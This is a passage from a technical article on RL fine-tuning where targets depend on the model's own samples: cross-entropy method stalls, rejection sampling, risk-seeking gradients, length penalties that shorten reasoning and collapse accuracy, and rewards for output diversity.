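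The mean stops moving whatever fraction is kept, but the fraction affects where it stops. It stops at 2.01 when keeping the top half and at 3.87 when keeping the top 1%. A steeper reward makes no difference, because the method uses only the ranking.

Any distribution concentrated on a single value is a fixed point here, since all its samples tie. Performative optimality doesn't help to choose between these fixed points. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) points out that all policies would score the same if the update also counted the movement of the cutoff. GRPO's average advantage is likewise the same for every policy.

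### Preserving the spread

The most direct remedy is a floor on the standard deviation. With a floor of 0.1, the mean in the example would advance by at least 0.1755 every round. Near a real maximum, however, the floor stops the distribution from converging on it.

Whether the spread grows or shrinks also depends on which mean the refit measures it around. The elite samples are close to their own mean but far from the old one. Around the old mean, their variance is $1 + 1.282\,d = 3.25$, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.80 instead of shrinking to 0.411. CMA-ES, a widely used search algorithm, measures the spread this way. Ollivier and colleagues calculate that its basic update does not stall on such a slope at any step size, provided it keeps fewer than half the samples.

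Their own framework, information-geometric optimization, relies on small steps. It weights each sample by rank and moves the distribution along the natural gradient, the direction that gains the most for a given change in KL divergence, rather than for a given change in the parameters as with the ordinary gradient. They prove that with unlimited samples and infinitesimal steps, the cutoff for the chosen top fraction never gets worse. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2012) extends this result to any step size up to 1 for a class of distributions that includes the normal.

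A step of size 1 is the full cross-entropy refit, so their theorem applies to the search that stalls at 2.98, and its cutoff does improve every round. A search can therefore improve steadily and still stop short of the optimum. To prevent this, the step has to be small enough to preserve the spread of the samples.

How small depends on the details. In one version, the trainer fits the new distribution to a mixture, with a share $\delta$ of elite samples and the rest drawn from the current distribution without selection. In the example, each round then multiplies the variance by

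$$1 + 1.282\,d\,\delta - d^2\delta^2,$$

which is above 1 as long as $\delta$ is below 0.73. With an even mixture, the mean moves by 0.88 standard deviations per round and the standard deviation grows by 16%, so the search speeds up instead of stalling. If the trainer keeps the top half or more, every mixture shrinks the spread.

Small steps solve the problem only when the trainer applies them to the distribution as a whole. A more obvious method is to average the old and new means and, separately, the old and new variances. This leaves out the spread created by the gap between the two means, so the variance falls at any step size. The search reaches 3.73 with half steps, and no step size gets it past 4.22.

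The kind of gradient can also affect variety. Ollivier and colleagues tested a small neural network that defines a distribution over strings of bits, on a problem with two equally good solutions. Following the natural gradient led to a distribution that covered both solutions, while the ordinary gradient always ended up on one. Language-model trainers generally use variants of the ordinary gradient, but one simple test is weak evidence about how much variety their models lose as a result.

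### Losing an option for good

Strings of symbols are closer to a language model's responses than numbers are, and they bring a different kind of failure. The usual update for strings moves each probability $p$ part of the way towards the symbol's frequency $w$ among the elite samples:

$$p \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,p + \rho\,w.$$

*Convergence properties of the cross-entropy method for discrete optimization* (Costa, Jones and Kroese, 2007) shows that under this update with a constant $\rho$, every probability converges to 0 or 1, so the search ends up producing a single solution. Making $\rho$ small enough brings the chance of sampling the best solution at some point during the search as close to 1 as desired. *Online variants of the cross-entropy method* (2008) calls the process a "trapped random walk".

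For example, suppose a symbol's probability has fallen to 0.001, each round draws 10 samples, and $\rho$ is 0.1. Until the symbol appears again, its probability shrinks by 10% per round. At that rate of decline, the expected number of appearances over all future rounds is $0.01 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 0.1$, so the symbol has at least a 90% chance of never reappearing, even if the best solution requires it.

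Wu and Kolonko (2014), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Generalized Cross Entropy Optimization Algorithm*, prove that with a constant $\rho$, all samples are the same solution after finitely many rounds, and that this solution may not be the best. The statistics updated with a constant step keep fluctuating, but here the sampling noise disappears as the distribution narrows, so the search cannot leave that solution.

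Hu and Hu (2009), in *On the performance of the cross-entropy method*, connect the method to stochastic approximation in order to study whether and how fast it converges. Hu, Hu and Chang (2012), in *A stochastic approximation framework for a class of randomized optimization algorithms*, do the same for a wider family of sampling-based searches. In that reading $\rho$ is a step size, and a shrinking schedule is the natural thing to try. Wu and Kolonko show that the search is certain to sample a best solution eventually if

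$$\sum_{t}\prod_{m=1}^{t}(1-\rho_m)^L = \infty,$$

where $L$ is the length of the string. Steps of $1/(L(m+1))$ in round $m$ qualify, but they are hopelessly slow. For a string of just 20 symbols, it takes hundreds of millions of rounds for the steps to add up to 1.

Wu and Kolonko also construct a schedule with occasional large steps separated by increasingly long runs of tiny ones. Under this schedule, the distribution converges, the samples never freeze, and a best solution appears with certainty, but they could not show that the distribution converges to that best solution. Drawing larger samples is a more practical defence. On a standard test problem, drawing slightly more than $L^2$ samples per round finds the best solution within $L$ rounds with a probability that approaches 1 as $L$ grows, even with a constant $\rho$.

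Retaining older data also helps, and Ollivier and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The trainer can reweight samples from earlier rounds to match the current distribution and pool them to estimate the ranks, or it can include the best solutions found so far in every ranking. The second method keeps a good solution in the training data once it has appeared, but does not help with solutions that have never appeared.

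### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the language-model counterpart of the cross-entropy method. The trainer samples several responses per prompt, discards those that fail some standard, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. If the standard is a quantile of the model's own scores, repeating the procedure gives the cross-entropy method.

A language model is far more flexible than a normal distribution. If it could reproduce the distribution of kept responses exactly, each round would remove everything below the cutoff and multiply the remaining probabilities by 10. After $n$ rounds the policy would be the original one restricted to its best $10^{-n}$. In the earlier example the cutoffs would be 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and so on without limit, so the stall at 2.98 comes from fitting a normal distribution to the kept samples. With finite samples, exact copying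 could never produce anything better than the best response in the first batch. Any further progress depends on how the model generalizes from the responses it keeps, which this theory doesn't describe. The loss of variety is severe either way, since three rounds leave only the top thousandth of the original distribution.

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model stops this narrowing. Suppose responses above the cutoff earn 1 and the rest earn 0, and the trainer fully optimizes the policy in each round with a penalty of weight $\beta$. As in Mroueh's recursion, the new policy is the reference model with the probabilities of rewarded responses scaled up, here by $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the others. Let $u_t$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score above the cutoff in round $t$. Working out where the new policy's own top fraction begins gives

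$$u_{t+1} = q\,\big[e^{-1/\beta} + (1-e^{-1/\beta})\,u_t\big].$$

The feedback gain is below $q$, so the cutoff settles almost at once. With $q = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, it goes from the reference model's top 10% to its top 4.3%, then 4.0%, then 3.9%, and stays there. Without the penalty, $u_t$ falls tenfold every round and never settles. (This assumes unlimited samples, no tied scores and a policy that can take any form.)

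Published results often concern a fixed standard, such as whether an answer is correct. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 3,000 maths problems and fine-tuned the model once on the correct ones. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 29.0% to 45.8%, and the average rate of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts rose from 57.5% to 66.1%. The second measure rose less, which suggests that part of the improvement came from repeating solutions the model could already find, but a single round of filtering did not reduce the range of problems it could solve.

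Discarding the incorrect responses limited the gains. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the correct responses alone improved from 22.5% to 25.6% accuracy. It reached 37.0% when Liu and colleagues also used the incorrect responses, with a small negative weight and a loss designed to keep training stable. The same change raised the larger model's accuracy from 45.8% to 48.7%.

### Risk-seeking policy gradients

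Filtering treats every response above the cutoff alike. A risk-seeking policy gradient instead maximizes the average score of the policy's top fraction, $J_q = \mathbb{E}[R \mid R \ge b]$, where the cutoff $b$ moves with the policy. For scores without ties, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_q = \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[R \ge b]\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Subtracting $b$ accounts for the policy's effect on its own cutoff, which the filter leaves out. If an update makes responses above the cutoff more likely, the cutoff has to rise to keep their share at $q$, and the responses that drop out each have reward $b$. With the subtraction, the update increases a fixed function of the policy, so small, accurate steps cannot cycle. In the normal example, that function is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations, so training widens the distribution as it raises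 the mean.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the same objective stops training on a prompt once 10% of the responses are correct, because the top tenth is then all correct and $J_{0.1}$ equals 1. That may suit a search in which a checker can pick out one good answer from many, but not an assistant that gets a single attempt. A filter that keeps a tenth of all responses, chosen at random from the correct ones, would continue to push the success rate towards 100%.

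*RiskPO* (2025) applies quantile thresholds to language models and makes ties less common by scoring responses in groups. The trainer draws a batch of questions, samples several responses to each, shuffles them into "papers" that contain one response per question, and scores each paper as a whole. If the score is the number of right answers, a paper of five questions has six possible scores, compared with two for a single question. Two running estimates of a lower and an upper quantile of these scores are updated with the tracking rule from the section on stochastic approximation, and the policy update depends on both. The quantile estimates and the policy have separate step sizes.

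*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a second network to supply the threshold for each prompt and each risk level $\alpha$, the fraction of outcomes of interest. Here the concern is with bad outcomes, and the policy update subtracts a penalty from responses at or below the threshold. The paper's bound on the noise in the threshold network's gradient is proportional to

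$$\frac{1}{B\,\alpha_{\min}^2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4N}\right),$$

for $B$ prompts, $N$ responses per prompt and a smallest risk level of $\alpha_{\min}$. Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% raises the bound a hundredfold. Doubling the number of prompts halves it, while going from one response per prompt to infinitely many lowers it by only 20%.

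## Length targets taken from the model's own correct answers

A cutoff based on the model's own samples can apply to length as well as score. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and often write far more than the problem needs. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, where an ordinary model needs around 10. Long answers are slow and expensive, so developers add a reward for brevity during reinforcement learning.

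A single length limit would be too strict for some problems and too loose for others, since a competition problem may need thousands of tokens. Developers therefore often compare the length of each answer with the lengths of the model's other answers to the same prompt, which roughly indicate how difficult the prompt is. This requires no extra labels, but the limit changes as the policy changes.

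### Ways to set the target

Suppose four answers to a prompt are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens. The table compares these lengths with four targets.

| Length | Standard deviations from the mean | Within the median of 2,500 | Position from shortest (0) to longest (1) | Matches the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.07 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 2,000 | −0.53 | yes | 0.2 | no |
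| 3,000 | 0 | no | 0.4 | no |
| 6,000 | +1.60 | no | 1 | no |

These rules reward an answer for being shorter than the others, and they have no preferred length. If every answer were a tenth as long, only the lengths in the table would change. In the linear model of a lagging threshold, this corresponds to a feedback gain of 1, where the policy and the threshold fall together.

The mean length can fall quickly. Suppose that lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, and that each update shifts 2.5% of the probability from the longer half of the answers to the shorter half. The averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart, so the mean falls by 1.2% per update. After 50 updates, the answers are 45% shorter on average, and the reward still favors shorter answers as strongly as it did at the start.

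The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2025) lists a length penalty among its methods. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) tests a penalty that uses the shortest and longest responses in the group, as in the fourth column. It also tests a reward based on pairwise comparisons, in which the shorter of two correct answers earns more.

Li and colleagues' HAPO method tracks the length of the shortest correct answer to each question throughout training. It rewards answers that are shorter than this record and penalizes longer ones. The record can only fall, and it keeps falling even if the policy never changes, because drawing more samples turns up shorter answers. If lengths are normally distributed, the shortest of 8 answers is on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the shortest of 1,000 is 3.2 below. A lucky guess can also set a target too short for any answer that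 works through the problem.

### A penalty based on the mean and spread

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer of length $\ell$ a reward of

$$1-\alpha\,S\!\left(\frac{\ell-\bar\ell}{s}\right), \qquad S(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\bar\ell$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers to that prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.9. No correct answer gets less than 0.8, so even a very long one gets more than a wrong one.

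Arora and Zanette prove that the policy with the highest reward always answers correctly if the policy can take any form and every prompt has a correct response. The proof treats the penalty as a fixed function of length, although the mean and spread it uses come from the policy. The proof also does not account for real models making more mistakes when they write less.

That difficulty stops the shortening. Suppose again that the spread is 30% of the mean. For an answer of average length and $\alpha = 0.2$, writing 1% less raises the reward by about 0.19%. Training therefore favors shorter answers until a further cut of 1% lowers the success rate by more than 0.19% of its value. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the figure is 0.42%. Neither figure depends on the current length, so only grading against the answer key limits how short the answers become.

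In their experiments, 100 reinforcement-learning steps were enough to shorten reasoning substantially. A 7-billion-parameter model with $\alpha = 0.1$ went from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 on a standard set of maths problems, with an accuracy loss of 1%. As intended, the reduction depended on the problems' difficulty. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the model used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems and 22% fewer on competition problems than a model trained without the penalty. The strongest penalty, 0.4, quickly shortened a smaller model's answers and reduced its accuracy more.

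These runs subtracted the average reward of the other responses but did not divide by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. Arora and Zanette explain why with a group in which every answer is correct. If the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, their mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$. The shortest answer's advantage is then

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt3,$$

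whatever the value of $\alpha$. In such groups, a penalty of 0.01 pushes as hard as one of 0.4. When they tried the division, length fell quickly and accuracy fell sharply with it. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), which also measures length against the mean and spread of the correct answers, avoids GRPO because length penalties can make its policies collapse abruptly.

### The median rule in Metis-1.6

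Vollmer used the median rule to train the larger Metis-1.6 model, Logos, on maths and science problems. Correct answers received a reward of 1 if they were no longer than the median length and 0.5 if they were longer. Wrong answers received 0. The trainer subtracted the group's average reward from each reward and divided the result by a scale shared across the batch. The rule applied only to groups that passed a gate.

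Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the group is correct. Half of the correct answers earn 1 and half earn 0.5, so the average reward is

$$\bar r = p\left(\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\right)=0.75\,p.$$

A long correct answer has a negative advantage when $0.5 < 0.75p$, or $p > 2/3$. In a group of 16, this happens when at least 11 answers are correct.

| Share correct | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Wrong answer |
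|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.81 | +0.31 | −0.19 |
| 50% | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 67% | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 75% | +0.44 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| 100% | +0.25 | −0.25 | none |

(The advantages are before the division by the batch's scale.) Vollmer proves the general version. If long correct answers earn $1-\lambda$ and a fraction $q$ of the correct answers are short, the threshold is

$$p > \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda(1-q)}.$$

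A milder penalty raises the share of the group that must be correct before long correct answers have a negative advantage. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the median split, that share must exceed 95%.

Vollmer calculates this sign inversion correctly but wrongly attributes it to subtracting the group average. Without the subtraction, no answer would have a negative advantage, but long correct answers would still lose probability on average once the average reward passed 0.5, because the other answers would gain more and probabilities have to sum to one.

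The baseline argument from the first section needs a small adjustment here because one answer's length affects another's reward. The average reward depends on how many answers are correct but not on their lengths. In groups of 16, subtracting this average therefore reduces the expected push towards correct answers by a sixteenth and leaves the push towards shorter ones unchanged.

### An average reward that does not depend on length

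As with the simpler median rule in the first section, the reward curve can stay flat while answers shrink, because the average reward, $0.75p$, depends only on the pass rate $p$. (An odd number of correct answers raises the average slightly, and exact ties raise it more.) Arora and Zanette's reward behaves similarly, averaging $p(1-\alpha/2)$ at any length if lengths are symmetrically distributed. A developer has to plot length separately to notice the shortening.

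The performatively optimal policy under the median rule is therefore the most accurate one, however long its answers are. Answers get shorter only because each update treats the current median as fixed.

An example shows how far the two can diverge. A model can attempt a problem thoroughly, which always succeeds, or briefly, which succeeds 60% of the time. Lengths vary within each kind, but every brief attempt is shorter than every thorough one. The table gives the average reward of each kind in a large group, counting failures as 0.

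| Share of brief attempts | Brief | Thorough | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.71 | thorough |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | neither |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.50 | brief |
| 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.50 | thorough |

If fewer than half of the attempts are brief at the start, training removes them and the model always succeeds. If more than half are brief, the policy settles at 83% brief attempts and a 67% success rate. When a policy starts with 55% brief attempts, training lowers its average reward from 0.59 to 0.50. The example keeps the two kinds of attempt fixed, while a real model would also shorten the attempts within each kind.

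### What happened to Logos

Vollmer evaluated the model at three points in this stage of training. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the HMMT score comes from the 33 problems in a February 2026 maths competition.

| Checkpoint | GPQA Diamond | Median tokens on GPQA | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 52.0% | 13,857 | 39.4% |
| Start of the stage | 35.9% | 978 | 12.1% |
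| Step 40 | 43.9% | 1,122 | 36.4% |
| Step 50 | 41.4% | 1,002 | 42.4% |
| Step 78 | 34.3% | 676 | 24.2% |

The large drop between the first two rows happened in an earlier stage of reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the prompts in that stage were formatting and tool-use tasks solvable with a short checklist, and none were science questions. The model learned to be brief on the easy tasks and became brief on science questions too.

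The earlier stage had a second moving target, the maximum response length. The trainer lowered this limit by 4,096 tokens whenever few correct answers hit it in two successive cohorts of responses. The limit fell from 49,152 tokens to 20,480. In a later run on tool use, it fell from 20,480 to 4,096 within 20 steps. Shorter answers made the trainer lower the limit, and the rule could not raise it again.

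In the stage with the median rule, scores recovered and then fell. Vollmer's explanation is that the model improved until many groups passed the two-thirds threshold, and training then suppressed valid solutions of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. By step 78, the average pass rate had risen past 56.7%, so the average reward would have looked healthy while the science score was falling.

The step 50 result supports Vollmer's view that short reasoning alone was not the problem. Science answers at that step were about as long as at the start of the stage, but more of them were right. However, answers at step 78 were a third shorter than at step 50, which could explain the decline even if the sign of the advantage played no role. The pressure towards shorter answers exists on both sides of the threshold. The scores are also noisy, and the declines amount to only 6 problems on HMMT (from step 50 to step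 78) and 19 questions on GPQA (from step 40 to step 78).

Vollmer's remedy is to replace any negative advantage of a correct answer with zero:

$$A_i \leftarrow \max(0, A_i)\quad\text{for every correct answer } i.$$

The clamp prevents an update from directly lowering the probability of a long correct answer, but it does not stop answers from getting shorter. In a group where every answer is correct, it reduces the gap between the advantages of short and long answers from 0.5 to 0.25, so probability still shifts from long answers to short ones, about half as fast. The clamp has no effect at or below the threshold.

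The clamp has had little testing. Vollmer devised it after the maths and science run had finished, and did not repeat that run with it. Vollmer did use it in three other runs, on code, general knowledge and tool use, which lasted between 2 and 20 steps. The knowledge run raised the HMMT score from 12.1% to 33.3%.

### Separating correctness from length

Li and colleagues had described the same sign change a year earlier. In their example, three of six answers are correct and receive rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after a length penalty. The penalty changes the third correct answer's advantage from +1 to −0.17.

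DRPO compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other. It gives each correct answer a positive weight proportional to $\exp(-\ell/(C\tau))$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $C$ is the maximum length and $\tau$ controls the strength of the preference for shorter answers. It then scales the weights to average 1. A separate term makes wrong answers less likely. With $C = 8{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.25$, correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens get weights of 1.40, 1.09 and 0.51. Because the weights average 1, the length preference can shift weight toward shorter correct answers without reducing the total weight on correct answers.

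Because $C$ is fixed, the pressure to shorten also fades as answers get shorter. If the three answers shrink to 200, 250 and 400 tokens, their weights become 1.04, 1.02 and 0.94. Under the median rule, the pressure would be unchanged. Li and colleagues report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 77% less on grade-school maths with an accuracy loss of 1.1%, while the next-best method cut length by 68% and lost 4.3%. They attribute this to the absence of negative advantages, but the fading pressure could also have contributed.

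### Length terms on wrong answers

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of collapse by comparing rewards under otherwise identical conditions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps of GRPO with 16 responses per group. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of $0.3(1-\ell/L)$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is the maximum length. They varied the weight $\beta$ of a length term on wrong answers. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on 500 maths problems, where the original model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

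| Weight on wrong answers | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first seed | 88.0%, 3,937 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second seed | 80.6%, 1,634 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 87.6%, 2,912 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Every run with a positive weight collapsed, and so did one of the two runs without one. Even the run that Lee and colleagues call stable did badly on harder problems. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, was 33.2%, compared with 55.3% for the original model.

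Lee and colleagues conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse, and that even a tiny penalty is enough. This explanation does not fit their formula, which, as printed, favors longer wrong answers. The length term for a wrong answer is $-\beta(1-\ell/L)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a limit $L$ of 8,192 tokens, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.088 and one of 8,000 tokens gets −0.002. Their proof, however, assumes that the reward falls with length.

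The table fits the printed formula. Accuracy collapsed later when the weight was larger, as expected if the term worked against the shortening. The second run with no length term on wrong answers collapsed about as early as the run with a weight of 0.01. This is weak evidence because each positive weight had only one run, but it suggests that the bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared, caused the collapse.

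Two published methods in the comparison give the same impression. GRPO-LEAD, as Lee and colleagues write it, gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 regardless of length, and it also collapsed. ReCut gives a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, which favors longer ones. Of the formulas Lee and colleagues list, only a uniform penalty of $0.3\,\ell/L$ on all answers gives longer wrong answers a lower reward. It ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

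Their overall counts are hard to reconcile with the list. They report collapse in all 8 cases with continuous length terms on wrong answers and in 1 of 6 cases with correct-only or two-valued penalties. That makes 14 cases, but the paper describes 11 configurations. It gives formulas for nine of them and places only six of those nine in the first category. The second seed accounts for one of the extra cases. GRPO-LEAD has to be among the 8, although its printed formula ignores the length of wrong answers.

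### Why the advantages do not explode

The theoretical explanation in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* covers groups in which every answer is wrong, so the rewards differ only because of length. Lee and colleagues argue that as the lengths become more alike, the standard deviation of the rewards approaches zero and the advantages grow without limit. However, for two answers with different rewards, the standard deviation is half the difference between the rewards, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, as they also state in their own proposition. In a group of $G$ answers, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.9 for 16 answers.

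The division removes the size of the difference. Two wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens get advantages as large as those for 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, unless the trainer adds a large enough constant to the divisor. The length preference therefore never weakens, and its weight in the reward has no effect in these groups. Arora and Zanette had found the same effect for groups with only correct answers.

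Groups with only correct answers are also likely to matter more for a model this accurate. Lee and colleagues calculate that at a success rate of 20%, 2.8% of groups of 16 contain only wrong answers. At a success rate of 95%, 44% contain only correct ones. A bonus for short correct answers produces full-sized updates in all of these all-correct groups, which would explain how the correct-only reward could collapse too.

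They also claim that penalties with only a few possible values are safe, because the reward then has zero slope with respect to length almost everywhere. But a policy gradient doesn't use that slope. It compares the rewards of sampled answers, and two reward values are enough to make short answers more likely than long ones. Under the median rule in Metis-1.6, which had only three reward values, science answers shrank by 40% in 38 steps. Lee and colleagues' definition would not count this as a collapse, because it requires at least 200 steps of reduced accuracy. A two-valued penalty with a fixed length limit does stop favoring shorter answers once all answers fit within the limit, but that is because the limit is fixed.

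A high share of groups with identical rewards was a useful warning sign of collapse. In runs that collapsed, the share was more than half about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed under 35%.

*ERR+* (2026) still uses the kind of penalty that Lee and colleagues warn against. It measures each response's length in standard deviations from the group mean. It raises or lowers the reward for correct answers and also penalizes wrong answers that are longer than average. The adjustment passes through a function bounded between −1 and 1, so one extremely long response cannot dominate the group.

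### A moving budget with a controller

Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, gives a correct answer a reward of $1+\alpha_t\,g(\ell/B_t)$, with no length term for wrong answers. The budget $B_t$ is 0.85 times a moving average of the lengths of correct answers, but never less than 512 tokens. The bonus function is

$$g(x)=\frac{\log\big(1+5(1-x)\big)}{\log 6},$$

which equals 0 for an answer exactly at the budget and approaches 1 for a very short one.

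Taken literally, the formula leaves the reward undefined for any answer longer than 1.2 times the budget, because the expression inside the logarithm reaches zero at that length. This limit is only 1.02 times the moving average, so many ordinary answers exceed it. An answer of average length gets a bonus of $-1.19\alpha_t$, so the method penalizes typical answers as well as rewarding short ones. The training code must handle answers over the limit in some other way, and the result may depend on the method it uses.

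On its own, the moving budget would cause the runaway shortening it is meant to prevent, because it is always 15% below the average. If the average kept falling to meet the budget, it would drop from 5,553 tokens to the floor in 15 rounds. The floor stops the budget from shrinking further, but the pressure to shorten answers continues, since an answer half as long as the budget still earns a larger bonus than one that uses all of it.

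The controller adjusts the weight $\alpha_t$ according to accuracy. The weight starts at 0.02 and stays between 0.01 and 0.5. It grows by 2% at each adjustment unless a moving average of accuracy has dropped by at least 2 percentage points over the last 100 steps, in which case it shrinks by 5%. A smaller weight reduces the pressure in mixed groups, but in groups with only correct answers, GRPO's division cancels the weight, so the controller has almost no influence.

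ACOER nevertheless produced the best results in the comparison. After 1,200 steps, accuracy on the 500 maths problems was 88.4% with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before. On OlympiadBench, accuracy stayed at 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens. Token use fell most on the easiest problems, by 79%, and least on the hardest, by 53%. Accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

These figures come from a single training run of ACOER. One of the two runs with the simpler correct-only reward also reached 1,200 steps without collapsing, so one such run is weak evidence of how often ACOER would collapse. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of each part of ACOER. The lower starting weight (0.02 instead of 0.3) may have helped as much as the moving budget.

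### Fixed budgets and accuracy checks

A developer can also set a length budget from the model's own correct answers once and keep it fixed. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Moonshot AI method called Toggle that does this. Before training, Toggle sets each problem's budget to a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers to that problem. Training then alternates between phases with and without the budget. In the budget phases, a correct answer that exceeds the budget earns no reward, but only on problems where the model's accuracy has reached a set threshold.

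Toggle cut the output of Moonshot's K2 Thinking model by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance, even though a correct answer over the budget earns no more than a wrong one, which is a harsher penalty than in Metis-1.6. Negative advantages for long correct answers are therefore not enough to ruin a model when the limit is fixed and the penalty is removed as accuracy falls. The phases without a budget address a different problem that Moonshot had found, which is that models trained under rigid budgets kept cutting their reasoning short even when they had more tokens available.

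*LACONIC* (2026) sets a fixed budget for the average length and adjusts the weight of the length penalty during training to meet it. In 300-step runs with budgets between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the average length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed near it. Unlike relative targets, a fixed budget does not adjust to each problem's difficulty, but it lets the developer know in advance roughly where the average length will settle.

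Accuracy checks add a different anchor by weakening the length penalty when the model starts to fail. ALP, a 2025 method that *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares with others, adjusts the penalty separately for each prompt. Prompts with a high pass rate get a stronger penalty, so if shortening causes failures on a prompt, its penalty decreases.

*AALC* (2025) uses accuracy on held-out problems instead. Its length reward is

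$$1-\min\!\left(\Big(\frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{target}}\Big)^{k},\ \frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

where the target accuracy follows a schedule and $k$ controls how soon the length reward takes effect. Suppose that $k = 2$, the maximum length $L$ is 8,000 tokens, and accuracy is half the target. The first term is then 0.25, so all answers longer than 2,000 tokens earn the same length reward and the model has no reason to shorten them slightly. At 90% of the target, the reward depends on length for answers of up to 6,480 tokens. The protection is incomplete, because answers that are already below 2,000 tokens earn more for being shorter even when accuracy is poor.

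AALC and Toggle compare accuracy with a set level, while ACOER measures only recent changes in accuracy. A steady decline of 1.9 percentage points per 100 steps would never trigger ACOER's controller. Over 1,000 steps the model could lose 19 points of accuracy while the weight on brevity stayed at its maximum.

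## Rewards for differing from the other samples

Length rewards push the responses in a group to become alike. Sometimes a developer wants responses that differ, such as ten distinct story ideas or survey answers that vary as a population's opinions do. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces this variety. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a quality score alone, and its average number of distinct answers to an open-ended prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08 (*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*).

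A reward for variety has to compare each response with others, usually the rest of its group. Each response then affects the others' rewards, so the proof that subtracting the group average is harmless no longer applies.

### Ways to reward variety

DARLING, the method from the same paper, multiplies a response's quality score by the share of other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. A trained classifier decides which responses mean the same thing. If two of four jokes make the same pun, those two receive two thirds of their quality scores and the other two receive their full scores.

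*Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAPO, which trains a model to pick one item from a list of $L$ valid items and gives rarer picks a higher reward. A valid pick earns $1-(f-1/L)$, where $f$ is that item's share of the group's valid picks, and an invalid pick earns −1. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) penalizes final answers that recur within a batch. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) counts how many stories in the group share a genre, style or tone, on the grounds that models can exploit measures of wording and meaning.

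A reward can also target a particular distribution of answers. In *Sample What You Say*, the prompt states a probability distribution, and a response gets a higher reward if the other samples in its group give the same answer less often than the distribution specifies. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, a 1.5-billion-parameter model assigned heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% after.

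All these rewards measure variety within a group, not over time. *Outcome-based Exploration* points out that a model could give the same set of distinct wrong answers on every pass through the data without exploring anything new.

### A response's effect on its groupmates

Gao and colleagues work out what GRPO does with such rewards, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. For a response $y$ in a group of $G$, they define two quantities:

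$$\text{own}(y) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 \mid y_1 = y], \qquad \text{ext}(y) = \sum_{j=2}^{G}\mathbb{E}[r_j \mid y_1 = y].$$

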